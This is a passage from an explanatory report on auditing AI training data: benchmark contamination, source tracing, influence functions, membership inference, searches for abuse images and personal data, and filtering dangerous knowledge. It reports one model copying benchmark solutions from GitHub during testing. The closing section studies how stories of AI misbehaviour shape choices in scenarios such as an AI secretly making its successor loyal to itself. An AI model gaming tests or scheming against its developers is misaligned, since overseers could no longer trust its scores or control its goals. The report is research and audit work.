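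On three models whose training data was public, this method scored about 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four standard forms of membership inference mostly scored near 0.5 on the combined task. But both steps of the method depend on public code. The first needs projects from after the cutoff to estimate how often a model guesses correctly, and the second needs the project's history. Even new projects can cause false alarms if they contain old code. In the first step, 90.3% of false alarms came from new repositories that reused older code.

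The method suggests that memory contributes less to the public results for SWE-bench Verified than it used to. Removing the tasks that a model had probably seen lowered scores by 42.5% for models from 2023 and by 5.2% for models from 2025. Wu and colleagues attribute the change to better general ability. But the drop was larger than average on harder tasks. Each of the ten best entries lost more than 20% of its score on tasks that would take a person one to four hours.

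### Rewritten tests

If a model has memorised the wording of a test, changing the wording should lower its score. Chen and colleagues applied this idea to whole software projects. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did.

Together, the changes lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Rewording the bug report alone made no difference for two models and lowered a third model's score by 2.0 points, so an auditor who changed only the question would have found almost no effect. Changing the names in the code had the largest effect, between 6.0 and 7.4 points. The 14.4-point drop came from a model tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so it is not comparable with the others.

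To check whether disguised code is simply harder to work with, Chen and colleagues gave one model 110 tasks that were newer than the model itself. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without, although it needed more steps with the disguise. This supports memory as the explanation for the model's drop on older tasks, where the disguise lowered its score by about a quarter. But a drop of a quarter here would be only four or five tasks, and chance could hide a loss that small.

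Rewriting the questions also fails if the model learned from a reworded copy, because neither version is then the one it memorised. Where the method does work, it suggests that contamination harms some conclusions more than others. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title by comparing original questions with paraphrases. An inflated score may therefore still help a buyer choose between two models, but it is less useful for judging whether a model has crossed a fixed level of ability, which is one reason OpenAI tracks coding scores.

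### Fresh tests and the supply of public code

A test written after a model's training cutoff cannot have been in its training data. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites a benchmark on which two well-known models did worse on programming problems published after their cutoffs than on earlier ones. But once a test is published, later models can be trained on it.

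SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, has a typical history. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. By September the best score was 97.00%, and vals.ai, a site that ranks models, had archived the benchmark as too easy. That score is suspiciously high because OpenAI had examined 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, found serious flaws in about 82 of them, and judged those extremely difficult or impossible as written. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 84%. A higher score may mean that models have memorized what the hidden tests require, though they may also have become better at guessing it.

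OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation five months after making it, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) then repaired or removed 480 tasks with help from 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours on the work. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in the new version.

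Dan and colleagues also found that one leading model had copied solutions word for word from GitHub during the test, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of those results held up. Because the copying happened during the test and not in training, a search of the training data would not have revealed it, however complete the corpus.

Tests become less useful once models have trained on them, so benchmark builders need a steady supply of new public code. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live still add recent tasks. LiveCodeBench Pro, which uses programming contests, published its last public set for July to September 2025. A SWE-bench task needs a public bug report, an accepted fix, and tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. A project that closes its code or hides its tests can no longer supply these tasks.

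GitHub's growth suggests that raw material is not yet scarce. The tighter limit at present is probably the large amount of expert time needed to check tasks. AI agents' pull requests add to the supply, but a model-written fix is a doubtful standard for judging similar models.

Some benchmark builders try to keep public code usable as a test for longer by choosing projects that AI developers are less likely to train on. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a test of code review, uses pull requests from a six-month window, gives less weight to popular projects and takes extra code with copyleft licences. SWE-bench Pro also uses copyleft code. But The Stack v2 excludes files with such licences, so auditors cannot search it to check whether these tasks have leaked.

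Another approach is to write new tasks for old code. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) contains 100 change requests that engineers wrote for 87 open-source projects. The solution to each request is unpublished. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3%. These tasks do not depend on new fixes being published, but a model that knows the project well may still have an advantage, as Chen and colleagues' experiment with names suggests.

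### Private tests

Pigott published only 24 of the 100 tasks and kept the rest private to limit contamination. Others start with code that was never public. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test built from private code that the firm licensed from companies. The best model solved 38.8%, far below the scores on SWE-bench Verified. The test has only ten tasks, and they may be harder, so the gap does not measure contamination.

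Withdrawal can help auditors here. Code that a company no longer publishes could make a better test than anything on GitHub, because a model is less likely to have seen it. OpenAI now recommends privately written benchmarks for this reason.

Outsiders cannot check private benchmarks. OpenAI and Dan and colleagues found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because they could read the questions and the tests. Readers of a score on a private benchmark have to trust that somebody made the same checks. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's own Expert-SWE. OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 but did not disclose how it had chosen or checked the tasks. Ganhotra wants every published score, including those on private tests, to come with a record of such checks.

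As a compromise, *M-GATE* (2026), a language test, keeps its live questions secret but publishes its method, its results and sample questions never used for scoring. Another team could then build a similar test and check whether it ranks models the same way. Secrecy is still hard to maintain, because anyone who tests a closed model through its developer's service has to send the developer the questions.

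Material that creators have withdrawn makes a clean test only if no developer has a copy. A company's unpublished code may qualify, and so may an exam that a teacher never put online. Articles from *The Wall Street Journal* do not qualify, because OpenAI has a licence to use them. An auditor who wrote reading questions about recent *Journal* articles might find no match in any open corpus and wrongly conclude that the test was clean.

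## Linking a model to the texts it was trained on

Suppose a language model answers a question about a river flood with a sentence that once appeared in a local newspaper. An auditor could ask which training texts contain the sentence, which ones caused the model to write it, or whether the developer trained on the newspaper's article. The answers can differ. The newspaper may have taken the sentence from a press release that forty other sites also copied, and the model may have learned it from those sites. Or the developer may have trained on the article without it affecting this answer.

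The methods for answering these questions need different kinds of access to the model and different texts.

| Question | Method | Access to the model | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which training texts match this output? | Corpus search | The output | The training corpus |
| Which training texts caused it? | Influence functions | The weights | Candidate training texts |
| Did the developer train on this text? | Membership inference | The model's word probabilities | The text, plus similar texts known to be in or out of the training data |
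| Did the developer train on this text? | Extraction | The ability to prompt it | The text |

### Finding matching texts

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that searches a model's entire training data for word-for-word matches with its answer. It works on the Allen Institute for AI's fully open OLMo models. The largest one it covers was trained on 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Reading all of them for every answer would take far too long, so the tool uses a sorted index called a suffix array.

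A suffix is everything from a given word to the end of the corpus. If the whole corpus were "the cat sat on the mat", it would have six suffixes, which sort alphabetically like this:

```
cat sat on the mat
mat
on the mat
sat on the mat
the cat sat on the mat
the mat
```

Suppose the model writes "the cat slept". In alphabetical order, this falls between the last two lines. It shares "the cat" with the line above and only "the" with the line below, so the longest match is "the cat". No other line can match better, because the lines that share the most opening words with a phrase are always next to it in the list. The computer finds the place by repeatedly halving the list, which takes only about 42 steps even for 4.6 trillion entries.

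OLMoTrace repeats this search from each position in the answer. It then processes the matches as follows:

1. Keep only the longest matches, without broken words or matches that run past the end of a sentence.
2. Select the matches with the least common wording, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each match.
4. Merge overlapping matches and repeated documents.
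5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones.

In a test on 98 conversations, the first three steps took about 4.5 seconds per answer. Under earlier settings, a human expert rated the relevance of the top-ranked documents at 1.90 out of 3 on average.

In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tool breaks a short biography of the singer Celine Dion into several matching fragments. The fragments can come from different pages, so a passage full of matches need not have a single source. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that a document caused the answer or supports its claims.

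Small changes can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. For excerpts longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a competing tool did. Each new name interrupts the match and leaves short fragments that many programs share.

OLMoTrace searches the data an OLMo model was trained on, so withdrawal can't cause it to miss a source of that model's output. Withdrawal can cause misses when an auditor uses an open corpus to explain a closed model. For example, the search may rank a copy of a press release first, with no sign that the developer also had a newspaper's article on the same news. The developer could avoid this by running the tool on its own data, since the core software is free.

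### Estimating what caused an output

The direct way to find out whether a text caused an output is to retrain the model without it and see what changes. Nobody can afford to do that for billions of texts. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model instead. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula:

```
influence(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(z)
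```

Here z is a training text and q is the output. A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text. The gradient g(z) lists how much a small change in each of the model's parameters would change the loss on z, and g(q) does the same for the output. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average loss on the training data curves as the parameters change. A high positive score means the model would probably predict the output less well if it had not trained on z.

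Consider a model with two parameters, where g(q) is (2, 1). Text A has the gradient (2, 0) and text B has (0, 2). Multiplying each text's gradient by g(q) entry by entry and adding the results gives 4 for A and 2 for B. If the average loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, with Hessian values of 4 and 1, dividing by these values changes the scores to 1 for A and 2 for B. B now ranks higher because the other training texts constrain the first parameter more strongly, so removing A would hardly move it.

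The auditor needs the weights to calculate either gradient, which rules out most closed models, and also needs the text z to calculate g(z). But the formula gives a score to any text, including text the developer never used. Someone who scores an open corpus against an open-weight model with secret training data will always get a list of top candidates, even if the real sources are not among them.

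The calculations are also very large. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied influence methods to a model with 8 billion parameters that the researchers had trained on the English part of C4, which has 365 million passages. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) report in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* that one text's gradient for a model of this size takes up 16 gigabytes. Storing all 365 million in full would require nearly 6 million terabytes. Their compression method can work with less than 16 kilobytes per text, which would be about 6 terabytes for the same collection. They tested it on models with up to 32 billion parameters, but compared its predictions with retraining only on the much smaller GPT-2.

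### How well the estimates predict retraining

Researchers often judge these methods by the linear datamodeling score, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains. They train the model on many subsets of its data and check how well the method ranks the subsets by their effect on an output. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means one no better than chance.

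The standard formula for influence scores assumes that training has made the loss as low as possible and that the loss curves upward in every direction from there. Neural networks rarely meet this condition, so *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) interprets a score as the model's response to giving a text more weight, not as a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched the effects of real changes to the data.

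*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) got much better results by calculating how each text's effect passes through every step of training. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% portions of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a Google model, to follow instructions. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining, while existing methods did no better than chance. The method needs a separate pass back through the training run for each output, as Chen, Golubovic and colleagues point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026). An outsider would also need every training text in its original order, which only a fully open developer is likely to publish.

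MAGIC has not worked as well on full training runs, which are much longer than fine-tuning. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. MAGIC scored 0.17 to 0.22 over a full run, close to chance, but 0.86 to 0.99 over stretches of 100 steps in a somewhat larger model. The rankings of individual passages did not carry over to runs with a different random seed, but patterns for whole types of text did. For instance, worked examples and basic arithmetic facts had unusually strong effects in every run. It is therefore easier to defend a claim that a type of text shaped a model than that a single article did.

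Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the texts that three methods scored highest contain what the model learned. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on the same data without the sentences related to certain facts, then studied the facts that only the first model got right. With the best method, only 26% of the sentences ranked in the top ten mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. With another method, 66% mentioned only one part. Some of those sentences may have helped, because a model can become more likely to output a name that appears often in its training data. The methods did better on grammar, where up to 86% of the top sentences contained the relevant construction.

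Training texts are harder to identify when many of them teach the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned models on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. A method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when only one taught each fact, but it found fewer than 10% of the right documents when there were 50 per fact. BM25, the simple word search, did well throughout, although the distinctive invented names made the documents easier to match. Changing the loss used to calculate the gradients and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document together raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several influence methods.

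If open corpora lose their best news sources, influence methods will attribute a model's outputs to the texts that remain. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that wrong attributions could lead to unfair compensation for creators. A payment scheme that considered only texts in open corpora could also be unfair to a newspaper that had withdrawn its articles, paying it nothing even if the developer had trained on them.

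### Testing whether a text was used

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. The simplest version uses the average loss per token:

```
loss = -(log p1 + log p2 + ... + log pT) / T
```

Each p is the probability the model gave to the next token, and T is the number of tokens. Models tend to predict texts they trained on slightly better than similar unseen texts, so the tester chooses a loss threshold and counts any text below it as part of the training data.

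The true positive rate is the share of members that the test catches, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Loosening the threshold increases both. Researchers summarise performance across all thresholds with AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Loss also depends on how predictable a text is. A nursery rhyme may have a low loss even if the copy being tested was not in the training data, while a difficult physics paper may have a high loss even if it was. Stronger tests therefore compare the model with a reference model that did not train on the text. If both predict the text equally well, its low loss is not evidence that the model trained on it.

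### False success from date and style

To choose a threshold and measure the error rates, the tester needs some texts known to be in the training data and some known not to be. If the two groups differ in date or style, the test can appear to work when it is only detecting that difference.

*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a system whose output reveals nothing about its training data. An auditor compares books published before 2020, which were in the training data, with books published after 2023, which were not. Software can separate the two groups by vocabulary and topic alone, so an auditor who didn't account for the dates would wrongly conclude that the system had leaked its training data.

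The loss test can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model has trained on some books without any detectable effect on its loss for those particular books, but finds recent names and events harder to predict:

| Books | Used in training? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Published before 2020 | Yes | 2.80 |
| Published before 2020 | No | 2.80 |
| Published after 2023 | No | 3.00 |

Comparing the used books with unused books from the same period would show that the test doesn't work, but an auditor who compares them with the recent books will think it does. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which classifiers that never used the model beat published membership tests on several benchmarks, because the members and non-members were so different.

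Differences in style can be just as misleading. An earlier study of the Pythia models used e-mails from the company Enron, which are in the Pile, as members and e-mails from a spam collection as non-members. Cebere and colleagues found that software could separate the two collections from the text alone with an AUC of about 0.98. After they corrected for this difference, the comparison provided no evidence of leakage. File formats can also matter. When Banaei and colleagues compared papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, with text taken from PDFs, a model that had not trained on the inserted papers separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.84.

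### What the best tests can detect

Even under favourable conditions, it remains difficult to tell whether a model was trained on a particular text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used one of the strongest known tests on models with up to 1 billion parameters. They trained many reference models on text from C4. The test worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the weak signal in large language models to bigger training sets and fewer passes over them, which leave less trace of each text.

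Banaei and colleagues had an even better reference model. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a fully open model, with extra documents added. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by type, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to add. The reference was the Allen Institute's own run, which used the same data without the added documents. The table gives results for documents that were new to the model and used once in training. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that a whole collection was used, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

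| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None, loss only | 0.519 | Not given |
| Published version from before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Official run with the data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Official run with the data in the same order | 0.767 | 13 |

The test caught only 3.8% of the documents used in training, with the best reference model and a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unused documents. In a pool of 100,000 documents that included 200 used in training, it would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag 998. A refined version caught 8.8% of the documents used in training. The test did much better on short posts from Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. It caught 52.0% of the posts used in training when the researchers set a separate threshold for short Stack Exchange posts.

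The test works much better on texts that were repeated in training. It detected 6% of research papers the model was trained on once and 79% of those it was trained on eight times, although the second figure comes from only about 100 pairs. An article that many sites have copied is therefore easier to detect than a page that exists in one place, unless the developer removes duplicates before training.

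The evidence for whole collections is much stronger, but only if the comparison texts match the collection being tested. In one check, Banaei and colleagues used Stack Exchange posts as the comparison for 13 research papers that they had never inserted into the training data. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time, because inserting other research papers had made the model better at predicting research papers in general.

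These experiments required open corpora. To confirm that documents were new to the model, the researchers searched 8.3 tebibytes of its released training data for overlaps of at least 40 words, and replaced 156 candidates found there. If open corpora stopped growing, auditors could still repeat such work on old text, but they would have fewer recent texts for training reference models and fewer known members for calibrating a test on recent news or code. An auditor of a closed model also can't count a withdrawn article as a non-member, since the developer may still have a copy.

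### Audits without a new training run

Outside auditors can rarely retrain a commercial model or add documents to its training data. Cebere and colleagues developed an audit that needs only the finished model and two sets of texts, one known to be in the training data and one known to be outside it. A separate program first estimates, from each text alone, how likely it is to be in the training data. The audit then discards many of the guesses that would have been easy without the model.

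In one version, if the program assigns probability p to the likelier answer, the audit keeps the membership test's guess with probability (1 - p)/p. When p is 0.99, it keeps about one guess in a hundred. When p is 0.6, it keeps two in three, and when p is 0.5, it keeps them all. The remaining guesses are better evidence about the model because membership is harder to predict from those texts alone.

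The researchers tried this on a small GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, using machine-written passages as non-members. After 150 passes over the training text, the corrected result was between 0.67 and 0.76 on a scale where zero means no proven leakage. Without the correction, it would have been 1.86. Commercial models usually make far fewer passes over their data, so the signal in them is probably weaker.

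This audit measures how much a model reveals about its training data in general, and can't by itself show whether a developer used a particular novel. It also requires known members, which are texts known to be in the training data. Old Wikipedia pages may serve for an encyclopaedic model, but they are a poor substitute for news, fiction or code. As publishers withdraw from open corpora, auditors will find it harder to collect known members of those kinds unless developers identify some.

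### Making a model recite a text

In an extraction test, the tester gives the model the beginning of a passage and checks whether it continues the passage word for word. This does not require comparison texts. A long match is strong evidence that the passage was in the training data, because a model is very unlikely to produce several distinctive sentences in the right order by chance.

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested models for memorised text from Books3, the withdrawn collection of pirated books. They found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. But even the largest models they tested had not memorised most of the books.

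Extraction works best for famous works, which also have the most copies and quotations online. If a model reproduces a Harry Potter chapter, it must have trained on the text, but the developer could have taken the chapter from Books3, a fan site or a licensed edition. With an open corpus, an auditor can look for other copies and judge how likely each source is. For an obscure novel, failure to extract any text is weak evidence that the developer did not use it.

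Authors can test a model on their own books without an open corpus, since they have the text. Researchers who want to know how often models memorise books need a large collection, and the removal of Books3 left them without an official copy of one.

### How creators can use these tests

Creators who want to prove that a developer trained a model on their work can use the same methods. A columnist, for example, could compare published columns with unpublished ones from the same years. If an open-weight model predicts the published columns better and a suitable reference model does not, the developer probably trained on at least some of them.

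The unpublished columns have to be comparable to the published ones, however. If they are rough drafts and the published ones were edited, the model may predict the published ones better just because they are more polished. The test also needs enough pairs. A columnist may have the 87 that Banaei and colleagues needed with an ordinary published reference model, but most novelists do not have that many unpublished novels. A publisher or writers' association could combine many members' work, as long as the used and unused texts still matched in subject, date and style.

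Artists can use similar tests on images. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision–Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients*, compared the gradients of a picture and its caption with those of known training examples. The method's AUCs ranged from 0.637 to 0.927 in seven experiments. It requires the model's weights and reference samples known to be inside and outside the training data. The researchers also applied it to 810 captioned frames from Studio Ghibli films, and estimated that the models' training data contained about three times as much of this material as older methods had suggested. But they had no samples from the films confirmed to be outside the training data and used mismatched pictures and captions instead, so the true share is unknown.

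Work that has never been public makes a particularly good non-member. Cebere and colleagues point out that a developer who knows which texts an auditor will use can weaken the test by training on them or on similar texts. Nobody can do that with a manuscript that has been kept private. Creators who now keep new work offline are therefore building up useful comparison material, though they would have to share it with an auditor or run the test themselves. If the model is open-weight, they can run the test on their own computer without sending the manuscript to an AI company.

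## Searching training data for harm and hidden influences

An auditor looking for a leaked test or a copied newspaper column already has the text to search for. Other auditors search training data for anything that could hurt people, such as illegal images or private documents, without knowing what they will find. The best-known searches of this kind examined open datasets. In related work, safety researchers deliberately change a model's training data and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

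### What a word list removed from C4

C4's makers tried to keep out offensive text by discarding every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the corpus without this step to see what it had removed. Their version held 395 million documents and C4 held 365 million, so the step had removed about 30 million.

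They sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The team also used software to estimate each document's dialect. The list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The software had learned the dialects from tweets and may have mistaken some coarse language for dialect, which would exaggerate the difference.

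For this audit, the team needed the pages that C4 leaves out, which they got from the original Common Crawl release. With C4 alone, they could have seen that African American English was rare (0.07% of documents) but not how much of it the filter had removed.

Dodge and colleagues also searched C4 for exact copies of test material, ignoring capitals and punctuation. C4 contained between 1.87% and 24.88% of the reference answers for five tests of text generation. For QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question, C4 contained 53.6% of the sentences, which come from Wikipedia, but only 1.8% of the questions.

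In a third check, for prejudice, Dodge and colleagues found that a model built on C4 tended to associate Jewish people with good qualities and Arab people with bad ones. In C4 itself, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from *The New York Times* and absent in those from Al Jazeera. They did not show that the text caused the model's bias, but the differences between sources suggest that losing particular newspapers could change the associations in an open corpus.

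The team put online the version made without the word list, so other researchers could train on the text the list had removed. They also advised corpus builders to stop using such lists.

### Abuse images in open and closed data

LAION-5B, the list of picture addresses and captions that its makers withdrew in 2023, had supplied training data for Stable Diffusion and other image generators. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched it for child sexual abuse material. He relied mainly on child-protection organisations' hashes of known images, some of which were perceptual hashes that also match slightly altered copies. He also searched for pictures similar to the matches and used image-recognition software to find new candidates. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on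 Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the abuse images. They reported the addresses to American and Canadian child-protection organisations, and the Canadian one confirmed matches where it could.

Thiel's report identified 1,008 links. LAION (2024) then compared the whole dataset with Thiel's hashes and about 16 million more from two child-protection organisations, and found 2,236 matches, including the original 1,008. LAION calls this an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead. But the bound covers only images that had already been catalogued, because hashes cannot detect any others.

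About one entry in 2.6 million matched. A random sample of a million entries would have had roughly a two in three chance of containing no matches, so auditors needed the complete list to find them. LAION could check its entries without opening any links because it had calculated hashes of the pictures in early 2023. The hashes were originally meant to detect anyone who replaced a picture at a listed address to corrupt models.

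People who hold older copies of the dataset, or datasets derived from them, can also delete every entry that is missing from the cleaned version. Comparing the versions does not reveal which links led to illegal images, because tens of millions of other entries are missing too. LAION also removed all 399 links reported by Human Rights Watch (2024), which had found personal photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the dataset. LAION could confirm private information at only some of those links.

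Open data can go unchecked for years. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes an audit of NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors. The charity found nearly 680 images of minors that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful. The collection had been available for download since June 2019, and more than 250 academic works had cited it, used it or used software trained on it. After the charity sent a removal notice, the identified images were no longer available from the download site.

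Outsiders cannot carry out such audits on private training data. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) reports that Amazon sent the American clearing house for such material hundreds of thousands of reports about its training data in 2025. Officials said they could not act on the reports because Amazon gave almost no information about where the images came from. In April, Amazon (2026) told the chairman of a Senate committee that it had flagged 1,098,047 items and that human reviewers had confirmed only 4,376. The other 99.60% were false alarms. Amazon removed all the flagged items before training and later gave the clearing house the web addresses it had for the confirmed ones.

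The public learned the error rate of Amazon's scan because a senator wrote to the company. Anyone with the right hashes could have checked LAION's work, but outsiders cannot check how many illegal images Amazon's scan missed.

### Personal data and refusals in CommonPool

CommonPool, released in 2023, lists 12.8 billion pictures and captions from Common Crawl releases dated 2014 to 2022. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) downloaded a random 0.1% of it and searched the sample for personal information. Software read any text in the pictures and flagged possible names and identity numbers. The researchers then inspected flagged items themselves, because the software often mistook random digits for account numbers.

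They found passports, driving licences and credit cards with their security codes. To estimate the number of résumés, they searched for terms such as "curriculum vitae" and narrowed the results by hand:

| Step | Entries left |
|---|---|
| Matched a search term | 3,770 |
| Picture still downloadable | 3,634 |
| Legible and not obviously fake | 805 |
| Matched a real person's online profile or news coverage | 168 |

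The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, so the 168 résumés in it suggest a total of about 168,000. Allowing for sampling error, the team estimated the total at between 136,000 and 200,000. The true figure is probably higher, because the search missed résumés without those terms and the last step excluded people with no public profile. Some résumés gave the applicant's religion or disability, or the birth dates of their children.

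CommonPool's makers had tried to protect privacy by blurring faces automatically. Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 pictures and checked its results by hand. They estimated that the blurring tool had missed faces in at least 100 million pictures across the full dataset, though most of those faces were small.

Withdrawal had already reduced what these auditors could see. Every picture in CommonPool was available when its makers compiled it in March 2023, but 21.4% of the sample failed to download in April 2025. Dead links caused 35.4% of these failures, and refusals of permission caused 19.0%, or about 4% of the sample. Some of the refused pictures still opened in a browser, so the websites were probably blocking the download program. A developer that had downloaded the dataset in 2023 could still have all the pictures.

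The program also fetched pictures that owners had tried to protect. By default it obeys a refusal attached to an individual picture but ignores the site's robots.txt file. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, examined an English-language part of the sample in which 50 web domains supplied 2.1 million pictures. Of these, 538,431 came from addresses whose robots.txt file fully barred OpenAI's GPTBot, and 313,920 from addresses that fully barred Common Crawl's CCBot. CCBot obeys robots.txt, so the owners had probably barred it after it copied their pages.

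Lee and colleagues could not always tell what an owner had agreed to, because CommonPool lists each picture's web address but not the address of the page that displayed it. Many pictures are hosted on a storage company's servers, and that company's terms of service reveal little about what the photographer or the website wanted. The researchers want future datasets to include the page address.

These audits have not led to a correction like LAION's. When Hong and colleagues published their findings, the download program's maintainers knew that it ignored robots.txt but had not fixed the problem. Fixing it would respect owners' refusals, but the next auditor who used the program could download fewer pictures.

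### Removing dangerous knowledge

A search can show that training data contains something harmful, but not what effect it has on a model. To measure the effect, researchers have to train models on different versions of the data.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep an open-weight model from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. Developers usually add safeguards after the main training, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove them with a little further training. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, mostly from the open corpus DCLM. They trained one model on all the text and the others on filtered versions.

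The filter had up to two stages:

1. A program looked for technical terms taken from 24,453 biology documents. It flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main corpus, each containing at least two of the terms.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, decided which of the flagged documents were really about dangerous topics.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed everything the first stage had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

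The filtered models did poorly on questions about weapons-related biology, while their general abilities showed no decline. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. They could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and none of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with such prompts.

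The benefit of filtering may grow with a model's size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, where filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering by pushing a model away from unwanted knowledge during training. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, their model with 1 billion parameters needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model whose training data had only been filtered.

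This research does not require current web pages. O'Brien and colleagues used a corpus from 2024, and their comparison would have worked on an older one with enough of the biology they wanted to remove. Current text matters to a developer who wants to filter out a technique published this year, because a list of terms from older papers may not catch it.

### Adding stories about AI

Public writing about AI includes many stories and warnings about machines that deceive people or resist being switched off. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes a model more likely to choose similar behaviour. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, mostly from DCLM. They trained one model on the ordinary text and another on a version without most discussion of AI. For two more, they added machine-written documents, equal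 to about 1% of the total, to the ordinary text. AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The first group of questions came from articles and similar sources, and the second came from textbooks. The added documents dealt with situations like those in the first group, and the team wrote none for the second.

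| Training text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing existing discussion, and the improvement carried over to the textbook questions. It also lasted through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. After that training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good stories chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The harm from the bad stories did not last, and after the same training, the model trained on them chose badly less often than the one without added stories. All these results come from tests in which the model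 chose between two written answers, which may not predict what a model would do as an agent with real tools.

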